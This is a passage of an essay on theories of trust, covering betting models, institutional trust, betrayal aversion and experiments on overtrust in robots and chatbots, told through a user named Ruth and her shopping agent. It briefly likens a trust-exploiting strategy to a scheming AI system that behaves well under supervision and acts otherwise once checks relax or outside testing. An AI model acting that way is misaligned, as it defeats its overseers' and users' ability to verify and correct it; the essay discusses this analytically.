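The formula assumes that its factors are independent, which they often are not. People who doubt their own ability may give up sooner, and Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves point out that a capable trustee can create opportunities. The size of the resulting error depends on the probabilities. If ability is 0.6 and willingness 0.9, the probability of having both must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the formula's result of 0.54 is off by at most 0.06. If each is 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

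The standard fix is to multiply the probability that the trustee is able by the probability that he is willing *given that he is able*. This gives the exact probability that he is both, but the trustor has to know how ability and willingness are related as well as how likely each is.

Even without that complication, the numbers are hard to obtain. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the strength of a belief reflects both how probable the trustor thinks something is and how confident she is in that estimate. Ruth might put an agent's ability at 0.6 because it passed 60 of 100 tests, or because she is guessing. If she lowers the guess to allow for her ignorance, it is no longer simply a probability, and she can't safely put the product into the betting formula.

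One way to assign numbers to these beliefs is to infer them from the kind of person or program the trustee is. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues simulate agents that choose medical specialists they have never met. They borrow a distinction from the economist Michael Bacharach and Gambetta between hidden qualities (krypta) and the visible signs of them (manifesta). An agent uses the signs to guess which category a specialist belongs to, then uses the category to estimate his skills and temperament. For example, a good dentist has a manual skill of 80 to 100, and a cautious person scores 90 to 100 for caution but only 40 to 60 for availability.

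The researchers chose these ranges themselves, so the simulation can show that such reasoning works under conditions designed to suit it, but not that real dentists fit the categories. Falcone and colleagues also assume that the signs are never deceptive. This removes the hardest part of the problem, because a dishonest trustee has an incentive to imitate the signs of an honest one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that language-model agents can appear confident and warm without having demonstrated any competence.

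Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues restate the theory in logic, which avoids the problem of finding numbers. They think a numerical score loses important properties of trust. Their version keeps the goals and capabilities, but Ruth would have no figure to compare with the 2/7 she needs to make the bet worthwhile.

The 2000 paper reports no experiments. In a review of the later book, *Trust Theory*, the sociologist Corinna Elsenbroich found the model broad and useful for sorting out concepts, but wanted much more contact with empirical research. She also doubted that anyone building a particular system would need such a general model, and was unsure how they would implement it. She cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who complained that the book hardly discusses behavioural game theory except to reject it as reductive.

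Some designers have nevertheless used the theory. For example, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) draws on it for questions that test language models.

An economist has a more basic reply, which is that the betting model already allows Ruth to calculate *p* by multiplying ability by willingness. She can also use ordinary probability theory to diagnose a failure. If the clumsy agent brings home a bad basket, there is an 87 percent chance (0.4/0.46) that lack of ability was at least part of the reason. For the biased agent, the chance is 22 percent. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) takes this approach, turning beliefs about competence and disposition into a weighted expectation inside a probabilistic model. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) similarly uses a network of probabilities to represent beliefs about a teammate,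 including what it can do and whether it is serving its own goals or the team's.

This reply rebuts much of the paper. Beliefs about ability and will explain where *p* comes from and what would change it, and the betting model can include them without losing anything. But the model does have to include them, because Gambetta's definition mentions only *p* and so leaves out the information Ruth needs to choose between retraining her agent and changing its incentives.

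Castelfranchi and Falcone also raise the possibility that a person might give a difficult task to someone she trusts but refuse to give an easy one to someone she doubts, even if the overall risk is the same. This is harder to fit into the economist's model, because if people behave this way when the payoffs are also the same, *p* is not enough to predict their choices, however carefully they estimated it. The economist could add a penalty for being let down by a person rather than by circumstances, but he would then be admitting that the source of the risk matters.

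Their case against Williamson is less complete. He could accept every distinction they make and still talk only about ability and incentives, without using the word "trust". They answer that trust is about somebody, whereas risk is about an outcome. On their view, a person who distrusts her neighbour suspects him and thinks badly of him, as well as giving him a low probability of doing what she needs. This is true of most distrust between people, but it is a clearer reason to keep the word in psychology than in the study of bank loans.

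They also complain that economists turn promises, friendship and norms into incentives without explaining how a belief about a norm gives someone a new goal. The complaint is fair, but their own formula has the same gap, since it has a number for intention but no account of how a promise would raise it.

### Trust without temptation

Castelfranchi and Falcone also think game theorists have picked too narrow a set of cases. In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch restricted trust to situations in which the trustor sees more to lose than to gain. Bacharach and Gambetta counted an act as trust only if it gave the trustee a selfish reason to let the trustor down. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that both definitions treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the model for trust in general. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if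 both betray than if neither does.

Their objection to Deutsch is that trust comes in degrees. A larger risk calls for more trust, but even a small risk calls for some, so trust does not begin only when the loss exceeds the gain. If trust always went against the odds, it would also be hard to explain why people say they don't trust someone *enough* to rely on him.

One objection to Bacharach and Gambetta is that people can also trust each other when they share a goal. Two friends carrying a piano downstairs rely on each other completely, and neither has anything to gain by letting go. Being trusted may even give someone a reason to do well, because it lets them show what they can do.

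Game theorists put temptation into their experiments because a trustee who has nothing to gain by keeping the money reveals little about his honesty when he returns it. This is a good reason to design the game that way, but it doesn't justify defining trust so that the friends with the piano don't trust each other.

The two kinds of case differ in which term of the formula is uncertain. In the trust game, opportunity and ability are both 1, since anyone can hand money back, so the degree of trust equals the trustee's willingness. In the piano example, willingness is close to 1, and each friend is unsure of the other's ability to keep hold of the piano.

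## Trust as checking less, and trust in institutions

For the first few weeks, Ruth reads every line of her agent's receipts. By the tenth week, she only glances at the total. Her estimate of *p* may have barely changed since week five, but she has stopped thinking about it. Several sociologists and philosophers regard this lack of deliberation as the core of trust.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann proposed the idea in 1968, in a short book later translated as part of *Trust and Power*. He starts by noting that so many things could go wrong on an ordinary day that someone who tried to consider them all would never get out of bed. Trust reduces this complexity, because a person who trusts acts as if some possible futures won't happen. She usually has some evidence for this, but she always goes beyond it. Distrust also simplifies life, because she still knows what to expect, but having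 to stay on guard makes it more tiring.

Economists can explain much of this. When Ruth was 95 percent sure of her agent, finding out whether it was honest was worth ten cents to her, so she shouldn't read the receipt if that takes five minutes. But working out what a check is worth also takes effort, and so does working out whether that effort is worthwhile. At some point Ruth has to stop without having calculated that she should. Economists can keep the betting model if they treat trust as a habit that tends to leave people better off, but they then have to give up the claim that trusting someone *is* judging that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

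The American sociologists J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert built on Luhmann in *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985). They argued that trust belongs to relationships and groups, and objected to psychologists who treated it as something inside one person's head. A person living entirely alone would have no use for it. In their account, trust has cognitive, emotional and behavioural sides. People trust beyond what the evidence supports, and do so more easily when they see others doing the same. A depositor leaves her savings in a bank partly because everyone else does. If the emotional side is entirely missing, they call what remains rational prediction. On this account, the anonymous one-shot trust game leaves out most of what it is meant to measure.

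The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reached a similar position from a different starting point in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether it is reliable. A climber who doubts her rope but has no other way down still relies on it, but she keeps checking the knot. If she trusted the rope, she could think about the rock instead. Because Nguyen's account covers objects as well as people, it can apply to Ruth's agent even if we haven't settled whether a machine can be a trustee in a fuller sense. Nguyen thinks limited minds have to work this way, although it leaves them vulnerable to whatever they have stopped questioning.

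Trust seems to require more than not questioning. A passenger who has never thought about the brakes on her bus isn't questioning them, but some people would say she has no attitude to them at all. Trust may also be compatible with questioning, since a patient can think hard about her surgeon's record on the morning of the operation and still trust him.

### A player who stops checking

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) turned Luhmann's idea into a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two players. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 to give the partner 2. Each player therefore gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gains 2.

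The standard strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. Most models assume that a player sees the partner's move for free. Han and colleagues add a cost, *ε*, for finding out whether the partner really cooperated. A shopper has to compare the goods with their description, for example, or count her change. Tit-for-tat players pay this cost in every round. Han and colleagues' trusting players do the following:

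1. They begin with tit-for-tat and check every round.
2. They count the partner's cooperative moves and subtract the defections.
3. When the count reaches a threshold *θ*, they cooperate without checking, except that in each round they still check with probability *p*<sub>c</sub>.
4. If a check reveals a defection, they return to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

In the main version of the model, *ε* is 0.25, *θ* is 3, *p*<sub>c</sub> is 0.25 and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 37.5 each, because they pay for 50 checks. Two trusting players check about 15 times and earn 46.3. The trusting player's advantage per round is

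*ε*(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)(*r* − *θ*)/*r*,

where *r* is the number of rounds. It comes to about 0.18 here, and grows when checks are expensive or the relationship is long.

Strategies then spread by imitation through a population of 100. Each player compares her average payoff with another player's, and the higher his is relative to hers, the more likely she is to copy his strategy. If a trusting player's average payoff is 0.18 higher than hers, she copies him only slightly more than half the time, but small advantages add up over many comparisons. Trust is nearly six times as likely to spread from one player to 99 tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat is to spread from one player to 99 trusting ones.

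The population also contains players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and trust-based defectors, a type designed to exploit trust. A trust-based defector cooperates until the threshold and then defects in every round. Against a trusting player, he defects undetected for four rounds on average, earning 8, and earns nothing after she catches him. His total is about 10, far below the 46 that two honest players each make. If she checked only one round in fifty, he would make about 64, more than an honest player. Cheating and honesty earn the same when she checks about one round in 29.

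The trusting player loses more from being cheated than the cheat gains. She ends with a payoff of −12.5, mostly because she keeps paying to check him for another 43 rounds after catching him. A real customer would go elsewhere, so the model probably exaggerates the danger of trusting.

Even so, the trusting strategy was the most common when a check cost between 0 and 0.3. Tit-for-tat did about as well when checks cost nothing, and players who always defected took over when the cost was very high. If trusting players checked too rarely, they lost out to tit-for-tat, trust-based defectors or constant defectors, depending on the cost of a check.

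Han and colleagues also scaled all the payoffs up and down to represent dealings of different importance, while keeping the cost of a check the same. In games of about 20 rounds, trust did best when the stakes were moderate. When the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, a check cost more than a round of cooperation was worth, and constant defection won. When they were a thousand times their usual size, the trust-based defectors won. That second result depends on the trusting players still checking only one round in four after the threshold, even though a check costs almost nothing relative to the payoffs. Most people would check a house purchase more carefully than a grocery bill. In longer games, trust did well even when the stakes were high.

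Han and colleagues expect people to rely on this shortcut more with intelligent machines than with each other, because machines are harder to check. A user can't see why a sales program recommended a product. The program has limited ability to explain itself, and its designers may have built it to hide things. But their results support this prediction only up to a point. If checking becomes hard enough, refusing to cooperate does best, which for a shopper would mean not using the program. They present the prediction as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

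### Separating trust from cooperation

In the trust game, the amount a trustor sends measures her trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that this confuses trust with one of its effects. If trust means cooperating, nobody can ask whether trust increases cooperation. They propose measuring trust by how much people reduce their checking after a partner has behaved well. Observers can see this without knowing what happens inside a person or a language model.

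This let them run the same strategies in other games. In a Stag Hunt, a player does best to cooperate if the partner does, so the only danger is that the partner won't. In a Snowdrift game, each player would rather the other did the work but would do it alone if necessary, like two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. The temptation to defect against a cooperator is strong in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game but absent from the Stag Hunt.

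Trusting players were common in all three games, but adding the two trust-based strategies to the population raised cooperation mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had little effect in the other two. In a Stag Hunt, players who check help to get cooperation started. Once it is established, players who always cooperate do well and never lose payoff by checking, so trust adds little. High trust and high cooperation can therefore occur together without trust causing the cooperation.

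The results change when players sometimes defect by accident. One slip between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of retaliations. A trusting player who checks a quarter of the time misses three quarters of the slips, so cooperation continues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped cooperation most when players slipped in 2 or 3 percent of rounds. With slips, trust also helped in the Stag Hunt. Checking one round in 25 instead of one in four raised cooperation further in the two milder games but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

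This suggests that Ruth could gain from missing some wrong bags of flour, if noticing them would make her abandon a good agent. The benefit depends on how badly she would react. She could also read the receipt and forgive the mistake, but the model doesn't allow this, and its players can't regain trust once they have lost it.

The proposed measure also has a gap, because players who always defect never check their partners but plainly don't trust them. Perret and colleagues avoid this in the model by counting only strategies that start by checking and then check less. In an experiment, someone who doesn't pay for a check might trust her partner, have given up on him, or not care about the money. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record how her checking changed over time and whether she kept relying on him. In an earlier experiment with a repeated trust game, which Perret and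 colleagues cite, people checked less when they had to pay for it, and less again in later rounds, much as trusting players do in the model.

Perret and colleagues also compare the trust-based defector to a scheming AI system, which behaves well under close supervision and pursues other goals once supervision relaxes. In the model, this defector knows exactly when its partner will start checking less. Han and colleagues point out that this is the worst case, since a real exploiter would have to use resources to find out.

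### Following a robot past the exit

The models assume that people stop checking after good experience. But in a virtual-reality study from the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes (Turlock Journal, *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, 2026).

홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes an experiment in which about 300 students put on headsets and entered a copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk. A robot guided them, took two wrong turns and admitted both. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew hot air. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told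 them to follow it.

Fifty-nine percent of the students followed the robot past a safe exit or hiding place, towards the flames or the gunfire. The figure was 69 percent when the robot looked human and 49 percent when it didn't. The students seem to have taken the situation seriously, because every one of them escaped or hid immediately when the robot shut down.

The cost of checking can't easily explain this. The exit was in view, and the flames showed that the robot was going the wrong way. A player in Han and colleagues' model would also have subtracted the two wrong turns from her count. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay close to others, which is dangerous if they see a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Narrowed attention could be included in the model as a higher cost of checking, but the wish for company could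 not. Participants who liked the robot more were also more likely to follow it into danger. A comparison with a human guide who had got lost twice would help show how much of the effect is specific to robots.

The result fits earlier work, including *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), a Georgia Tech study by Paul Robinette and colleagues. In UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. In another experiment, described in UC Merced's profile of the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook, over half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

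But people don't always overlook a robot's errors. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. People have time to become suspicious during a conversation but not during a fire, which may explain why the results differ.

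### Calibrated trust and "cognitive surrender"

Following a machine is a mistake only if the machine is wrong often enough. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the trustee's reliability, an idea common in research on automation. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) adopts a widely used definition from that field, which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The definition comes from a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who distinguished two ways to get calibration wrong. A person can trust a system too much or too little overall, or can trust it the right amount on average but fail to tell when it is reliable and when it isn't.

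This distinction helps in interpreting the best-known recent experiments on reliance on AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on others.

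| Condition | Correct answers | Followed the advice, if they asked |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

People opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. Those with access to it were also more confident, at 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those working alone. Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think.

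But the chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it got about 51 percent of the puzzles right, better than the 46 percent they would probably have managed alone. Using it was reasonable, but they could barely tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, even though they could have checked the arithmetic in a few seconds. Ruth has the same problem if she is right to use her agent but never notices which baskets are padded.

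In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy but left the pattern intact. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent among the others, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. So people can become better calibrated when they have a reason to check and learn whether their answers were right. Frequent users of the chatbot, though, were still 44 points more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

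People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow bad advice. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that using AI isn't irrational and that the main issue is calibration. He also described the puzzles as a clean demonstration, not a full account of how people use AI. The experiments don't explain the difference between the humanoid and the plain robot at Merced because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Shaw and Nave did not test whether a humanlike manner causes cognitive surrender.

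Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still notice that they don't know something. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible division of labour.

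In the first experiment, people who could consult AI declined to answer 6 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent for people without it. In a later experiment, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Paying ten cents for a right answer and taking away ten cents for a wrong one made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately. These incentives had little effect on how often people declined until the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question. Even then, people with access to AI declined only 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent for people without it.

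With those stakes, a person should answer if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI put their confidence at about 74, so answering made sense given that estimate, but the estimate was mistaken. The mistake may not have been foolish, since stronger models available at the time often answered most of the questions correctly, and people used to those models had some reason to expect good answers. Participants needed to know that this model was weak on this kind of question, and they could not have learned that from its fluent replies.

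### The machine, its maker or the rules

Ruth can't learn that sort of thing about every product she uses, so she mostly assumes that somebody else has checked. Luhmann calls this system trust, meaning confidence in an institution or a technical system rather than in a known person. His main example is money. A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote doesn't have to trust the customer, because she relies on other people to accept the note in turn and on a central bank to protect its value. She couldn't check the bank's work herself, so she relies on specialists within the system to monitor one another.

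The British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed the idea in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). People who go upstairs at home rarely know anything about building regulations, but they don't expect the floor to give way. They trust the expertise behind the house without knowing the experts. Giddens pays particular attention to "access points," where the public meets somebody who represents the system. A doctor's seriousness or a flight attendant's cheerfulness reassures people about things they can't see. A chat window is also an access point, but it has no human representative who might look nervous, and the company can make the program sound calm whatever state the system is in.

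Under Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X", Ruth can trust the program, the company that built it and the rules that bind them both, each for different things. She may trust the program to recognise plain flour, the company not to sell her preferences to a cereal brand, and her card issuer to refund a fraudulent charge. Bad news would affect each of these differently. If she reads about a bug, she will be wary of this version until the company fixes it. If she reads that the company takes secret commissions, she will probably doubt its other products too, even those that have worked perfectly. And if the law stopped requiring refunds, she might give up on shopping agents altogether, though she thought no worse of hers than before.

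Inspection by someone else can be cheap when many users share the cost. If an auditor spends $25,000 testing an agent with a million users, each user's share is 2.5 cents, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read one receipt. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that designers make a machine's activities transparent either to users or to expert auditors bound by professional codes. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), the computer scientists Bran Knowles and John Richards drew on Giddens to argue that public trust in AI depends mainly on such institutions. Members of the public can't assess the systems themselves and often have no say in whether an organisation uses them in their case.

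System trust shifts the problem of calibration to the auditor, who has to decide how often to check and who faces the same trust-based defector as everyone else if a system behaves differently under test. Users rarely see the auditor at work, so their confidence may outlast the inspections that justified it. As Lewis and Weigert's account would suggest, users may also draw confidence from one another when none of them has checked.

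On relational accounts of trust, Ruth may not have to pick out a trustee first. In *Can we trust robots?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh contrasted the picture of separate individuals who decide whether to trust with one in which people already live in relationships of trust, with each other and with the technology around them, and start deciding only when something disturbs those relationships. The second picture describes Ruth's tenth week better than the betting model does. It is less useful when the flour is wrong, because she then needs to know whether to retrain the program, complain to the company or ask for her money back, and the relational picture doesn't identify who or what is responsible.

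The last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments offers some support for both pictures. The AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as it often does in search results, so people never had to decide whether to consult it. They declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent among people who saw no advice. When a wrong answer cost money, they declined 7 percent, so a few of them were considering the chance of being wrong.

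## How betrayal differs from a lost bet

If Ruth's neighbour took her card and kept the change, she would feel hurt as well as lose money. The philosopher Annette Baier made this difference central to her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, arguing that trust is open to betrayal as well as disappointment. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits.

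Richard Holton used this contrast to define trust in 1994. He thought that trusting someone to do something means relying on him to do it while being ready to feel betrayed if he doesn't and grateful if he does. He imagined a shopkeeper who learns that her new assistant has a conviction for petty theft. She can decide to trust him with the till without first believing that he is honest. She hardly trusts him by Gambetta's definition, because her confidence is low, but she does by Holton's, because she will feel betrayed if money goes missing, as she wouldn't if the drawer jammed.

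Holton was drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 described resentment, gratitude and similar feelings as reactive attitudes. When we have them, we treat another party as answerable for its conduct. If someone treads on my hand by accident, Strawson observed, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt would provoke a kind of resentment that the accident would not. He contrasted these attitudes with an "objective" one, in which we see a person as something to manage, cure or train. The law makes a similar distinction. Bohnet and Zeckhauser point out that the parties to a contract can agree to exclude liability for accidental harm but not for intentional harm.

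An economist can still ask whether this difference affects people's decisions. If people expect betrayal to hurt more than bad luck, they should want better odds before risking betrayal than before taking a bet.

### The lowest odds people will accept

Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed their yes-or-no trust game to detect this extra reluctance, which they called betrayal aversion. Trusting brought the trustor $15 or $8, depending on the trustee's decision, and refusing brought her $10. To measure her reluctance, they asked each trustor for the lowest share of honourable trustees at which she would trust. If the true share was at least that high, she trusted, and her own partner's decision determined both payoffs. Otherwise, both got $10.

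The trustor names the odds she would need, not the odds she expects, so she may think that nearly all strangers are crooks and still name 30 percent. She also gains nothing by exaggerating. If she would accept 40 percent but names 60, she misses a bet she wants whenever the true share lies in between.

The researchers then asked other people the same question about a lottery. They placed 29 white and 71 black marbles in a bowl, to match the 29 percent of trustees who had honoured trust, and kept the proportion in a sealed envelope taped to the blackboard until everyone had answered. A white marble paid $15 and a black one $8. In one version the participant played alone. In the other, a passive partner received the trustee's payoff, $15 after a white marble and $22 after a black one.

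| What decided the outcome | People deciding | Average answer | Median | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, playing alone | 25 | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery, with a passive partner | 29 | 32% | 29% | 29% |
| A trustee | 31 | 54% | 50% | 75% |

The purely monetary break-even point is just under 29 percent, and most people who faced a lottery answered close to it. People who faced a trustee wanted much better odds. Dislike of risk can't explain the difference, since the lotteries were equally risky. Dislike of ending up $14 behind somebody else can't explain it either, because the passive partner also finished $14 ahead after a black marble. If anything, people took the gamble slightly more readily when it affected a partner. In that version, 28 percent of people accepted odds below the break-even point, presumably because the partner gained whichever marble came out.

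The trustors' 54 percent implied that being cheated felt as bad as losing another $3.87. The same calculation gives 35 cents for the lottery with a passive partner, which leaves about $3.52 attributable to a person having made the choice. On these figures, people minded losing $2 to a partner who cheated them about as much as losing $5.50 in a random draw.

The betting model can therefore include betrayal, and the extra term has passed a test it could have failed. But the term affects a decision only in proportion to the chance of betrayal. If Ruth is 99 percent sure of an old friend, a betrayal cost of $3.52 lowers the value of trusting that friend by less than four cents. The readiness to feel betrayed that Holton describes doesn't shrink with the chance of betrayal, and betrayal by the old friend would probably hurt most. Ruth might make the same choices about a friend and a reliable clock,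 so her choices won't always show which of them she trusts.

### Other explanations for the gap

The participants were students, and each answered only one version of the question. The gap appeared among men and women, and among white and minority students, so it doesn't seem to come from one unusual group. It is less certain what the gap measures, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser list several alternative explanations. People may dislike giving up control to someone else or having to judge a stranger's character. They may also not want to put the stranger in an awkward position, or to owe their money to his kindness.

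They reply that in other experiments employers have paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. Anger at betrayal explains this better than a wish for control does. However, it only shows that people are angry afterwards, not that the Harvard students were trying to avoid that anger when they named their figures.

Experiments that let people avoid learning whether they were betrayed help separate the fear of betrayal from the fear of losing money. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, investors could keep a safe $5.00 or trust a partner. About two thirds of partners betrayed them, but trusting was still worth $6.38 on average. Investors were generally willing to risk the money, but many were unwilling to risk learning that their own partner had chosen to betray them. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) reports that 46 percent of investors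 in a similar treatment avoided this knowledge. These investors seem to have been protecting their feelings rather than their money.

Loss aversion is a more serious problem for the original design. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, and they often treat anything less than they expected as a loss. Suppose a trustor expects most strangers to be decent but has no particular expectation about a sealed envelope. Getting $8 will then feel like a bigger loss in the trust game than from the envelope, so she may ask for better odds in the trust game even if betrayal itself doesn't bother her.

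Aimone and colleagues removed this difference by taking the odds in both games from the same group of trustees. In one game, a lottery with those odds replaced the trustee's decision. They had all 56 participants answer for both games so that they could measure each person's betrayal aversion.

| Group | Share of participants | Odds wanted from a person | Odds wanted from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
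| Wanted better odds from a person | 44.6% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| Wanted the same odds | 23.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Wanted better odds from the lottery | 32.1% | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

Aimone and colleagues consider the results consistent with earlier work, and the largest group was averse to betrayal. But the average gap was only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original experiment. Part of the original gap may have come from different expectations, although answering both questions could also have led people to make their answers more alike. I would also be careful with the third of participants who wanted better odds from the lottery, whom they loosely call "betrayal seekers". If people answer each question a little carelessly, some will land in that group by accident, and others will look betrayal averse by accident.

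Another objection concerns ambiguity, or not knowing the probabilities. People often prefer known odds to unknown ones, and unknown odds may trouble them more when the outcome depends on a person than when it depends on marbles. In 2020, the economists Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker treated ambiguity as a rival explanation to betrayal aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser hid the odds in all three versions, which helps, but they didn't measure how participants felt about unknown odds.

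In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) measured trustors' attitudes to ambiguity and their beliefs about how others would behave. The trustors faced either a human trustee or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Replacing the human with the machine changed neither the attitudes nor the beliefs. Attitudes to ambiguity did affect trust, so the objection is partly right, but trustors still trusted humans less than the machine when the analysis controlled for attitudes and beliefs.

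The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found that people were more willing to take a risk on a stranger than to accept a gamble with equal odds. If betrayal aversion alone explained their choices, they should have been less willing. Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute the result to "principled trustfulness", the idea that people feel they ought to trust.

The two findings can both be right. Someone who names a minimum percentage is setting a general policy, which gives no individual reason to take offence, but refusing to trust a specific partner treats him as a likely cheat, which may feel rude. Fear of betrayal discourages trust, while reluctance to insult a stranger encourages it, and the way an experimenter asks the question may determine which is stronger. If so, $3.52 is the price of betrayal under one procedure and shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings.

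### When a machine keeps the money

People can apparently feel betrayed even by objects. Aimone and colleagues describe research in which car buyers had to choose between two airbags. One carried a 2 percent risk of death in a serious accident. The other carried a 1 percent risk, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the force of the airbag would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. The second airbag is safer, but many people are reluctant to choose it. The researchers suggest that we trust safety devices to protect us, so it feels like a betrayal when one of them causes the harm. Airbags have no intentions, so either betrayal doesn't require them or people are reacting to something else, such as a dislike of being killed by something they bought.

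Money games give a clearer comparison because the machine can copy human behaviour exactly. If people dislike betrayal by a person but not by a machine, they should trust the machine more even when it cheats equally often. Delle Foglie and colleagues' result fits this prediction, as does a brain-imaging study that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, in which the rate of trust was 63 percent with a computer and 49 percent with a human.

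Cameron Kormylo and colleagues tested the same idea with financial advice in *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025). Participants in an experimental market could delegate to an expert, who was either a human or an algorithm, and the risk of betrayal was the same in both cases. Betrayal aversion significantly reduced their willingness to delegate to the human, but the researchers found no such aversion towards the algorithm. Participants who avoided the human's advice earned 20 percent less as a result, while there was no such loss with the algorithm.

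Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 40 percent chance of getting an honest basket from either her neighbour or her software agent. Trusting either is worth $10.80 on average, compared with $10 for doing her own shopping. If she is like the average participant at Harvard, and treats the agent like a bowl of marbles, she will use the agent, because she requires only a 32 percent chance of an honest basket from it. She will turn down the neighbour, from whom she requires a 54 percent chance, and give up an average of 80 cents to avoid the risk of betrayal.

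But this doesn't always happen. In Schniter, Shields and Sznycer's *Trust in Humans and Robots* (2018), 387 people, mostly undergraduates, played the investment game with $10 and tripled transfers. Some trustors faced a human, and others faced a "robot", a program that returned a sum picked at random from those human trustees had returned after receiving the same amount. A third group faced the same kind of robot, but whatever it didn't return went to a human who made no decisions. Afterwards, participants rated their emotions on a five-point scale.

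The table shows the average amount sent and the correlation between the trustors' emotions and their results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the emotion rose exactly in line with the result, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Trustee | Sent | Size of loss and anger | Low earnings and frustration | Net return and gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $6.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Robot | $6.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
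| Robot playing for a human | $6.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Trustors sent almost the same amount in each case, and none of the differences was close to significant. Two effects could have cancelled out if generosity raised the amounts sent to humans and fear of betrayal lowered them, while neither applied to robots. The robot playing for a human should then have received the most money, because it combines a human beneficiary with no human betrayer. It did, but by only 17 cents. So this experiment gives no sign that lower betrayal aversion led people to trust machines more. An ordinary investment game may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect, since it doesn't measure what odds people need before they trust.

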